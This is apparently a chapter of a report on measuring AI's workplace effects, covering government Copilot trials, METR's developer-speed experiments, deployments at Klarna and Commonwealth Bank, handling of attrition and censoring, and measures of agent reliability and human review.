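Between October and December 2024, 20,000 British government staff tried the same product. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, the Government Digital Service (2025) reported that the staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year. A minister told Parliament that the experiment had used a "robust methodology" (UK Parliament, 2025).

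The Copilot experiment had no comparison group. Near the end, 7,115 users estimated how much time Copilot saved them per day on average, which required them to imagine the same day without it. They chose from bands ranging from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and analysts used the midpoint of each band (60 minutes for the highest). The users who answered were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had not used it at all, while about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days.

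The Department for Business and Trade took part with 1,000 licences and published its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It also started with reported times, taken from diaries in which 300 staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. But the department then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had not used the result, or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

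For example, someone uses Copilot to make an image in half an hour that would otherwise have taken two hours. The unadjusted saving is an hour and a half. If that person would not have made the image without Copilot, the adjusted figure is a loss of half an hour. The adjustment may understate the benefit, because some new tasks are worth doing, but it avoids counting unnecessary work as a saving.

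The department also watched six staff with Copilot and five without it do assigned tasks. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results.

| Task | Saving reported in diaries | Saving after adjustment | Observed time, with and without Copilot | Observed accuracy out of 5, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 12.6 and 41.6 minutes | 4.0 and 2.5 |
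| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 7.5 and 7.7 minutes | 4.3 and 4.0 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 hours | 0 hours | 10.8 and 18.5 minutes | 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 hours | 0.6 hours | 25.0 and 20.6 minutes | 1.5 and 2.7 |

The diaries suggest that Copilot saved two hours on each piece of data analysis, but the observed users were slower and less accurate than their colleagues. On presentations they were faster but much less accurate. Summaries were the only task on which they were much faster and also did better work. A manager who had only the cross-government figure of 26 minutes would not know which of these uses to encourage.

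The observed results are nonetheless weak evidence, since they come from 11 people who were not randomly assigned. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity, but added that testing this had not been a key aim. This does not show that Copilot made no difference. The department had given about 30% of its licences to randomly selected staff, to make the pilot more representative. It could have compared them with the staff who were not picked in the random selection, at little extra cost.

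A third evaluation, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), used the adjusted comparison. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025, and the department surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users about the time they spent on eight routine tasks. The unadjusted saving was 10 minutes a day. Adjusting for factors such as grade, age and job made little difference, but adjusting for interest in AI raised the saving to 19 minutes.

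The department's explanation is that AI enthusiasts spend longer on such tasks anyway, which hides part of the saving. That is possible, but people had already used Copilot for months when the survey asked how interested they had been beforehand, and a good experience may have affected their memory. Accounting for this one question nearly doubled the estimate, so accounting for another could change it again, in either direction.

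The 19 minutes is also not comparable with the Government Digital Service's 26. It is an average of the savings on the eight tasks, which range from 9 to 26 minutes each. Added together, these savings would come to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe.

### Why saved time may not raise output, pay or profit

Even an accurate measure of time saved doesn't show what people did with the time. In the Copilot trial, workers with access answered about as many email conversations as before and spent as long in meetings. They had more uninterrupted time, but whether they used it well could not be determined from the logs. Dillon and colleagues defined uninterrupted time as blocks of at least half an hour without email. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they put the saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some of those tasks may be valuable without appearing in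 any measure of output.

Saving time on one task also doesn't finish the work sooner if a slower step holds it up. A civil servant who drafts a briefing an hour sooner may still wait for Thursday's meeting to approve it. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) suggest that workers can change their email habits alone but need everyone's agreement to shorten meetings. They found as many firms with significant falls in meeting time as with significant rises, so the average may hide opposite responses. If Copilot makes meetings more useful, some teams may hold more of them.

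A company makes money from saved time only if it produces and sells more, or pays for fewer hours. Suppose ten employees each really save 26 minutes a day. Together they save 4 hours and 20 minutes, more than half of one person's working day. But if the company keeps all ten on the same hours, sells no more than before and pays for ten AI licences, its profit falls.

Gains from AI raise workers' pay only if employers decide to share them. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that employers may not reward the use of tools they did not introduce, and that workers may accept easier or more pleasant work instead of higher pay. Workers may also overestimate how much time they save, as software developers did in an experiment by METR. Overestimation can't explain everything, since 97.7% of the Danish users themselves said chatbots had not affected their pay.

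The Danish study could still have missed a small rise in pay. A saving of 26 minutes is 5.8% of a 7.5-hour day. If a quarter of that saving reached workers' pay, they would earn about 1.4% more, which is within the 2% limit. The study also provides little evidence on output or profit, because the company accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard ended in 2022.

### Spillovers and small trials

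All these comparisons can fail if the AI also affects people who don't have it. Suppose each agent in a 20-person support team closes 20 cases a day. Ten of them get an AI assistant and start passing difficult cases to the other ten. The agents with the assistant then close 24 cases a day each, and the others close 18. Comparing the two groups would show a gain of 6 cases per agent, but the team's average has risen only from 20 to 21. Such effects can also hide a benefit, for instance if users share the assistant's answers with colleagues in the comparison group.

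Difference-in-differences misses any effect that users and non-users share. If chatbots had cut everyone's pay by 3%, the comparison would show no effect. Chatbots can affect non-users too. In Denmark, 4% of non-users reported new work because of chatbots. Among teachers who had never used one, 10% did, and much of that work was dealing with students' use of AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such shared effects were small. Almost all non-users said that chatbots had not changed their pay, and the 11 occupations' share of the country's total hours and earnings stayed steady at 20%. This evidence is fairly convincing for pay up to the end of 2024, but less so for hiring. Early-career jobs declined in several of these occupations, though no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. That could mean AI was not responsible, or that both kinds of employers had stopped hiring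 because they expected AI to do the work.

Evaluators can limit spillovers by assigning whole teams at random, but this makes a trial less precise. Members of a team tend to have similar results, so ten people from one team provide less information than ten from different teams. The usual correction divides the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a team and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between teams. With 400 people in teams of ten and a ρ of 0.2, the trial is about as informative as one with 143 people assigned individually.

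A trial can instead assign tasks at random, so that each person does some with the AI and some without. Differences between people then matter less, but the design fails if working with the AI changes how people work without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs of this during outages of the support assistant. Agents who had been using it still performed better than before they received it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. A trial that switched the assistant on and off between chats would have missed that part of the benefit.

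Before starting any trial, evaluators should work out the smallest effect it could detect. For two equal groups of n people, a common approximation is:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2/n)

Suppose insurance staff close an average of 20 claims a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary from person to person) of 5. A trial with 200 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.4 claims, or 7%, at the usual 5% significance level. With five in each group, about as many as in the Business and Trade department's observed tasks, the true difference would have to be almost 9 claims, or 44%, for the same chance of detection. A trial that small will usually miss a worthwhile improvement. If it does find a significant one, the estimate is probably too high, because only very large measured differences reach significance.

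A large trial can also be imprecise on some outcomes. Dillon and colleagues found no significant change in the number of documents workers completed, but only about a third of participants regularly used Word. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% fall to a 10% rise, so Copilot could have had a useful effect on the number of documents completed that the trial could not detect.

### Choosing a design

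Published estimates also go out of date quickly. The final version of the support-agent study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues appeared in 2025, more than four years after the company began its roll-out. The Copilot and Danish studies covered tools from 2023 to early 2025, which are several generations behind those on sale in late 2026. Newer models may well save more time, but they will not remove delays such as a weekly approval meeting. The older percentages can help a company decide what to measure, but it would need to run its own comparison to find out what a current system would do for it.

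This often takes little extra effort. The software company could train only a few agents at a time, so some had to wait anyway. If it had drawn names to decide who went first, its roll-out would have been a randomised trial. The table assumes that the organisation can measure the same outcome for everyone in the comparison.

| Situation | Suitable design | What has to be true | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
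| There are too few licences for everyone, and staff work mostly alone | Assign people at random | One group's work does not affect the other's | Staff without a licence use another AI tool |
| Staff share or check each other's work | Assign whole teams at random | Teams have little effect on one another | Too few teams to detect a realistic effect |
| Each person does many short, similar tasks | Assign tasks at random | Using the AI on one task does not change the next | Staff learn from the AI or save hard tasks for it |
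| Everyone will get the system, but over several months | Introduce it in random order | Staff do not change their work while waiting | Using early starters as the comparison for late ones |
| Managers have chosen who goes first, and good earlier records exist | Difference-in-differences | Both groups would have changed by the same amount | Managers chose teams that were already improving |
| The system is in use, and no earlier records exist | Matched comparison with non-users | The records cover every important difference | Users were keener or more capable from the start |
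| Everyone got the system on the same day | Before-and-after, with at least a year of earlier data | Nothing else changed the outcome | Seasons, staff changes or recovery from a bad period |

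## Handling people, tasks and systems that drop out

Random assignment makes two groups alike, on average, at the outset. If people later leave the study, abandon tasks or stop reporting results, which evaluators call attrition, the cases left in each group may no longer be comparable. People can also refuse to join, or keep some of their work out of the study. This harms the comparison less, because access to the AI is still random among those who enter, but the result applies only to the people and tasks that entered. METR had both problems when it tested whether AI makes software developers faster.

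### METR's early-2025 experiment

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free not to use AI.

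The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning a 38% cut.

The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for how hard each task was:

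log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1. Without the adjustment, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, but those tasks were by chance slightly harder.

Becker and colleagues think overconfidence partly explains why a tool that developers were free to ignore slowed them down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and on tasks where they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They knew their large, old projects very well, which left less for the AI to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, and the models are now several generations old.

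Attrition probably doesn't explain the slowdown. The developers had promised to finish every task, but they failed to complete seven without AI and six with it. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task had proved too hard. If the dropped tasks were mainly hard ones on which developers could not use AI, the remaining no-AI tasks would have been too easy, and AI would have looked slower than it was. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI and only 110 without it, which is some reason for suspicion, though a fair coin would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. But Becker and colleagues reviewed the dropped tasks and found no link between dropping a task and whether AI was allowed, and developers who had left no promised task undone were slowed by 21%.

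One participant explained in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that some tasks were kept out of the study before random assignment. Important or daunting tasks were left out because they might have been assigned to be done without AI. Large, open-ended tasks, on which AI might have helped more, were also left out.

### The late-2025 experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from a wider range of projects, including newer and smaller ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

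| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimate for the returning developers moved by 37 percentage points, from a slowdown to a time saving, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes their result as essentially unchanged. How much AI had improved is still uncertain, because both late-2025 intervals include a slowdown and only 10 of the original 16 developers returned.

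METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

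The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If every developer had the same number of tasks and 40% of developers withheld a quarter of theirs, the study would be missing only 10% of the tasks. METR did not measure the actual share of tasks withheld.

### Whether 4% is a lower bound

METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers, because the tasks missing from the study are the ones where the developers expected AI to help most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

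Suppose that developers withhold 20% of their work, measured by the hours it would take without AI. AI saves 60% of the time on those tasks and 4% on the rest. These figures are invented, apart from the 4%. The total saving is:

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 4% = 15.2%

The study would therefore find only about a quarter of the real saving. But withheld tasks can't easily turn a small saving into a very large one. With the same savings of 60% on withheld tasks and 4% on the rest, developers would have to withhold 82% of their work for the total saving to reach 50%.

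The argument also depends on AI saving more than 4% on the withheld tasks. That's plausible, but it's based on the developers' expectations, and in early 2025 they expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. If AI made no difference to the withheld tasks, the total saving would be 3.2%, below METR's estimate. For the tasks that the new developers did submit, the interval includes the possibility that tasks took up to 9% longer with AI. So the true saving is probably more than 4%, but it could be less.

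A larger time saving may not mean an equally large gain in value. In a note on how people change their work when they have AI, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours writing four documents and four hours writing four pieces of code. AI then halves the time for code, so the old workload takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33%. But the engineer uses the spare time to write eight pieces of code instead of four. This new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI and now takes eight, a gain of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the engineer chooses tasks well, the gain in value is between 33% and 50%.

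The gap widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. If code took five hours by hand and one with AI, the same calculation would give 67% for the old workload and 200% for the new one, and METR's formula would give a 124% gain in value. Some of the withheld 20-hour tasks may be ones that nobody would do by hand, so AI has not really saved 18 hours on those.

### Distortions that can go either way

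Developers found it hard to say how long a task took when an AI agent did much of it, because they often worked on something else while they waited. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand, but with an agent it takes 15 minutes of the developer's attention, spread over an hour. AI appears to increase the task time by 50% if the developer reports the full hour, but to reduce it by 62% if the developer reports only the 15 minutes. The 15-minute figure also leaves out the effort of switching between tasks.

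Differences in the quality of the finished work can also bias the result. Some developers told METR that their work differed when they used AI, for example in code quality or the number of tests. The time saved understates the benefit if they used AI to write extra tests, and overstates it if they accepted worse code.

Unfinished tasks could also bias the result in either direction. If developers gave up on the longest tasks when they could not use AI, the remaining ones make work without AI look too quick, and the estimate of time saved is too low. If they gave up on short, dull tasks instead, the estimate is too high. The lower pay may have driven away people with well-paid alternatives, and nobody knows whether AI helps them more or less than it helps others.

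### Putting limits on what is missing

Evaluators can calculate how much the missing results could matter. Suppose a company assigns ten tasks to be done with AI and ten without it. Staff finish all ten with AI, in 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 hours. They finish only eight without it, in 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 hours. The finished tasks took an average of three hours with AI and four without it, an apparent saving of one hour.

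To calculate worst-case bounds, the evaluator replaces the two missing times with the most extreme values possible. If every task takes between one and ten hours, the evaluator calculates the result once with both missing times set to one hour and once with both set to ten.

To calculate Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, the evaluator removes tasks instead. Staff finished 100% of tasks with AI and 80% without it, so without AI they would have abandoned about two of the ten tasks in the AI group. Nobody knows which two, so the evaluator removes the two longest, then puts them back and removes the two shortest.

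| Calculation | Average with AI | Average without AI | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished tasks only | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Worst case, missing tasks take 1 hour | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Worst case, missing tasks take 10 hours | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Lee, without the two shortest AI tasks | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Lee, without the two longest AI tasks | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The worst-case range of 0.4 to 2.2 hours covers all the tasks. The Lee range of 0.5 to 1.5 hours is narrower, but it covers only tasks that staff would finish with or without AI. It is also valid only if everyone who would finish a task without AI would also finish it with AI. That could be false if an AI agent sometimes leaves the work in such a bad state that people give up. Neither range includes sampling error, which would be large with 20 tasks.

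Becker and colleagues used similar reasoning in the early-2025 experiment. For 27 tasks, nobody had reviewed the finished code by the end of the study, so the time for final corrections was missing. These corrections normally took 9 minutes without AI and 15 with it. Becker and colleagues assumed the missing corrections took a full hour in one group and no time in the other, and then the reverse. The estimated slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other, so the missing times could not have caused the slowdown.

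Lee bounds can't account for tasks that developers never submitted, because those tasks belong to neither group. Worst-case bounds can account for them if the evaluator knows roughly how much work is missing. In the example with 20% of work withheld, suppose AI could make the withheld tasks take anywhere from 50% more time to 90% less. The overall effect would lie between 7% more time and 21% less. An evaluator can narrow that range by asking developers to keep a list of every task they withhold, with a forecast for each.

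### METR's redesigns and later results

METR proposed several ways to reduce the problem. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the random assignment, but even more might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task would remove that choice, but the task might not resemble their normal work. METR also plans to use surveys, records of real AI use and tests of agents working alone.

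METR has since tried the fixed task in a pilot published in November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to make an AI training script run faster, and were randomly assigned to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing, and counting only active human time excludes the hours when an agent is running alone. But the pilot compares two models on a single task, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

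Records of AI use have the opposite selection problem from the late-2025 experiment, because they contain only the tasks for which people chose AI. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. The ratio of that estimate to the time staff spent ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven. METR treats these figures as rough upper limits. In a small check of eight code changes, about half of the estimated time was for work that the person would not have done without AI. The person with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once, which may have raised output or just added less valuable tasks.

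Surveys also miss people who don't respond. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring about their gains from AI, but about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so keen users may be heavily over-represented. The median answer was that AI made respondents three times as fast, though they put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and they knew about the gap between what participants believed and what was measured in the early-2025 experiment.

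Together, these results make it likely that AI now speeds up many developers, but they don't provide a single figure for how much, because they cover different people, tasks and models, and each method leaves out a different part of the work.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Whole deployments can also drop out after their owners have declared them successful. Two of the best-known examples are more complicated than the usual account of a company replacing people with AI and then reversing the decision.

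Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, according to the trade publication CX Dive. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders that the assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. By May 2025 the company was recruiting people for customer service again (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, according to Finextra.

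Klarna kept the assistant, however, and said AI would continue to handle simple questions. The new recruits joined a pilot scheme meant partly to replace outsourced workers. heise online's *After AI offensive* adds that Klarna had kept several thousand human agents all along. By early 2026 the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. It would therefore be wrong to record the renewed hiring as the end of the deployment, but a study that recorded only whether the system was still running would count a success and miss the fall in quality.

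Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. A spokesman said the bank's investment in technology was making it "easier and faster for customers to get help" (Cyber Daily, *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash*, 2025). The bank reversed the cuts in August. It told Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had never been redundant, but it did not say that the bot had failed.

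The bank and the Finance Sector Union also disagreed about call volumes. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports the bank's claim that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. Both could be right if, for example, weekly calls would have risen from 50,000 to 55,000 without the bot, and the bot handled 2,000 of them. Staff would then have 3,000 more calls a week than before, so the bank would need all of those 45 people even though the bot was working.

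### Deployments that are still running

When a study of deployments ends, many of the systems will still be in use. Evaluators can't count these as permanent successes, because some may fail the following month. Leaving them out is worse, because the remaining systems would all be failures. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, includes data from each system for as long as it was observed. A system that is still running when observation stops is called censored.

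Suppose that researchers follow ten AI deployments. Companies withdraw three of them, after 3, 8 and 14 months. The other seven are still running when the study ends, but they started at different times. Two have run for 5 months, two for 10 and three for 18. The Kaplan–Meier method calculates the share that survives each withdrawal date and multiplies these shares together:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every withdrawal date up to time t

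In this formula, d is the number of systems withdrawn on a date and n is the number still running and under observation just before that date.

| Month | Under observation | Withdrawn | Share surviving this date | Estimated share still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 77% |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 58% |

The better estimate of survival to 18 months is 58%. Counting the systems that had survived gives seven of ten, or 70%, but four of those seven had run for ten months or less, so nobody knows whether they will reach month 18. With only ten systems, the 58% estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 85%.

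The method assumes that censored systems face the same risk of withdrawal as those that researchers continue to follow. This is reasonable if the study ends on a fixed date and newer deployments resemble older ones. It fails if companies stop answering questions when a project is in trouble. Researchers should therefore follow up on every missing answer and compare the results with a worst case in which all the companies that stopped answering had withdrawn their systems.

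Researchers should also measure time from each system's launch. If they find a system six months after launch, they can include it in the calculation only from month six. Counting the earlier months would repeat the problem of collections that contain only successes, because a failure in those months could not have appeared in their data.

Researchers also have to define withdrawal in advance, because a company may replace its assistant with a better one, merge with a competitor or, like Klarna, keep the system but give people more of the work. A company may also keep a poor system because it has paid for a three-year contract, so continued use is not proof of success. Researchers can use a stricter endpoint, such as the first month in which a system falls below an agreed standard of quality.

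### When the model changes

A deployment can continue while the supplier replaces the model inside it. Suppose an assistant saves staff 4% of their time for three months, then 16% for the next three after an upgrade. The six-month average is 10%, which describes neither version. Someone buying the assistant in month seven would get the newer version, so the 16% is more relevant, provided the evaluator kept a comparison group throughout.

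To measure how long companies keep a supplier's *service*, an evaluator should keep counting through an upgrade. If the evaluator is measuring how long they keep a particular *version*, the old version's record is censored at the upgrade and a new record starts. This works well when the supplier upgrades everyone on the same day. If the supplier first upgrades the customers who are threatening to cancel, the old version will look better than it was, because the customers most likely to cancel leave its record before they can do so.

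In either case, the evaluator needs a dated record of every model change. Developers in METR's late-2025 study could use the latest tools, so the results combine all the models they used from August onwards. The fixed-task pilot avoids this mixing by assigning people to a named model, but a buyer can copy that design only while the supplier still offers that model.

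## Measuring how reliable a system is in use

A deployed system's results can vary from one run to the next even if its model never changes, and an average success rate doesn't show how much. Suppose two systems are each right in 90% of runs. One always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. The other has a 10% chance of failing each time it runs any task.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

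Evaluators can tell these systems apart by running each task several times. If p is the chance of success on a task and the runs are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries

pass^k = pᵏ, the chance of succeeding every time in k tries

Evaluators calculate these for each task and then average across tasks. Averaging p first would wrongly give both systems the same result.

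| | Always fails on the same tasks | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 90% | 99.999% |
| Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |

Pass@k counts a success if any of k attempts works, while pass^k requires all of them to work. Which measure is better depends on whether anyone can recognise a good answer. If a programmer lets a coding agent try a repair five times and keeps a version that passes the tests, pass@5 is the right measure, provided the tests are good. For work that goes out unchecked, pass^k is more useful. If five customers ask a chatbot about the same refund rule, each wrong answer reaches a customer, and a right answer to someone else doesn't make up for it.

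The names of these measures are easy to confuse. For example, *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses "pass@k" for a measure that does not count the best of k attempts.

### New measures for agents

An agent's average success rate can't show whether it copes with reworded requests or whether its stated confidence predicts its errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of general research tasks, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and asked the agents to state their confidence.

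Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so users still could not tell which answers to check.

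The slow progress may come partly from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For each task, they take the share of successful runs, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, though it has become much more useful. This definition may also help explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones. A buyer should read consistency scores together with pass^k, which rewards only consistent success.

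Errors in the tests can also distort the results. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those tasks the agents were more accurate and seemed less overconfident, because a faulty answer key counts correct answers as wrong and so makes a confident agent look overconfident. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and the study used only one agent set-up for each benchmark.

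### How errors build up over steps

An agent that processes an insurance claim may take dozens of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the agent completes ten steps without a mistake 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and fifty steps 8% of the time. To complete 90% of ten-step tasks without a mistake, it would need to get about 99% of steps right.

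Real errors are rarely independent. With the same 95% average per step, the chance of ten correct steps could be as high as 95% if all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, or as low as 50% if no two errors fall in the same run.

Errors often cluster, because one causes the next. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on scheduling patients' visits in a clinical trial. An agent that chose the wrong starting day got every later visit wrong too. Clustering leaves more runs free of errors, but the failed runs are worse.

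Agents can also recover from errors. Ritchie and colleagues gave models 150 support tasks at a simulated computer-parts shop. Some models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which was spelled without a space in the database, found nothing and reported that the shop did not carry those graphics cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and tried other searches. If an agent with a 95% success rate per step repairs half of its errors, its effective rate rises to 97.5%, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 60% to 78%.

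Evaluators can avoid assuming that steps succeed independently by measuring how often each step is right *when all the earlier steps were right*, and multiplying those rates. For example, they can start the agent at step four with correct results for the first three. These rates can fall as tasks get longer. In *AlphaEval*, agents that copied figures from several documents put about 5% of them in the wrong place on tasks with fewer than 20 data points, but about 25% on tasks with more than 100. Complete runs are still the best test of whether the agent finishes the job, while step rates help evaluators find the weak point.

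### The model and the people who check it

Customers may see far fewer errors than the model makes, because staff correct some of them first. Suppose that a model gets 85% of its outputs right and reviewers catch and correct 80% of the errors. Customers then receive correct work 97% of the time. In general:

share delivered correct = p + (1 − p) × r × c

Here p is the model's own success rate, r is the share of its errors that reach a reviewer, and c is the share of those that the reviewer catches. The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. All the figures in the table are invented.

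| Review | Model correct | Errors reviewed | Caught in review | Delivered correct | Errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85% | 100% | 80% | 97% | 30 |
| A random half | 85% | 50% | 80% | 91% | 90 |
| Everything, but in a hurry | 85% | 100% | 40% | 91% | 90 |
| The 30% of outputs that look riskiest | 85% | 70% | 80% | 93.4% | 66 |
| A random half, with a better model | 90% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 60 |

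In this example, reviewing only half the outputs triples the errors that reach customers. A manager who cuts back on checking because 97% of delivered outputs are correct is removing part of what produced the 97%. A better model would make up for the lost review only if it were right at least 95% of the time before review.

Reviewers may also catch fewer errors as they get used to approving. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, although most of those requests are probably harmless. An approval rate can't show how many errors people miss. To measure that, a company can plant known errors among the outputs, then remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a customer.

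People also change how they supervise a system as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors people caught, because they also interrupted when Claude was slow or when they already had what they needed.

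### How delegation changes the success rate

A company's logs, like METR's transcripts, leave out the work that people did without AI. People tend to hand over tasks that they expect to go well, so the logged success rate is usually higher than the system would achieve on all the work. As they come to trust it, they hand over harder tasks, and the logged rate can fall even though the model has improved. In this invented example, an office has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones a week:

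| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 40% | 55% |
| Tasks that staff hand over | Easy ones only | All |
| Logged success | 90% | 79% |
| Success if given all the work | 70% | 79% |

A manager who looked only at the logs would think that the upgrade had made the system worse.

The largest published study of success in everyday use comes from Anthropic, which makes the system it studied. For its January *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its Claude.ai app and a million records from its API, through which companies build Claude into their own software. Claude itself judged that 67% of tasks in the app and 49% on the API had succeeded. Anthropic compared these judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and describes them as directionally accurate but not exact.

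The gap between 67% and 49% doesn't show that companies get worse results than individuals. People in the app can correct Claude and try again, and the two groups' tasks differ. Each API record also contains only one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so the judge may have had no record of how the job ended.

On the API, success fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. If each hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, a 60% success rate at one hour would fall to about 8% at five. The much slower decline could mean that errors don't build up this way, or that people hand over only the long tasks that suit the model. Anthropic warns that success will look too high if users avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, and that better models may not raise the success rate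 because users may give them harder tasks.

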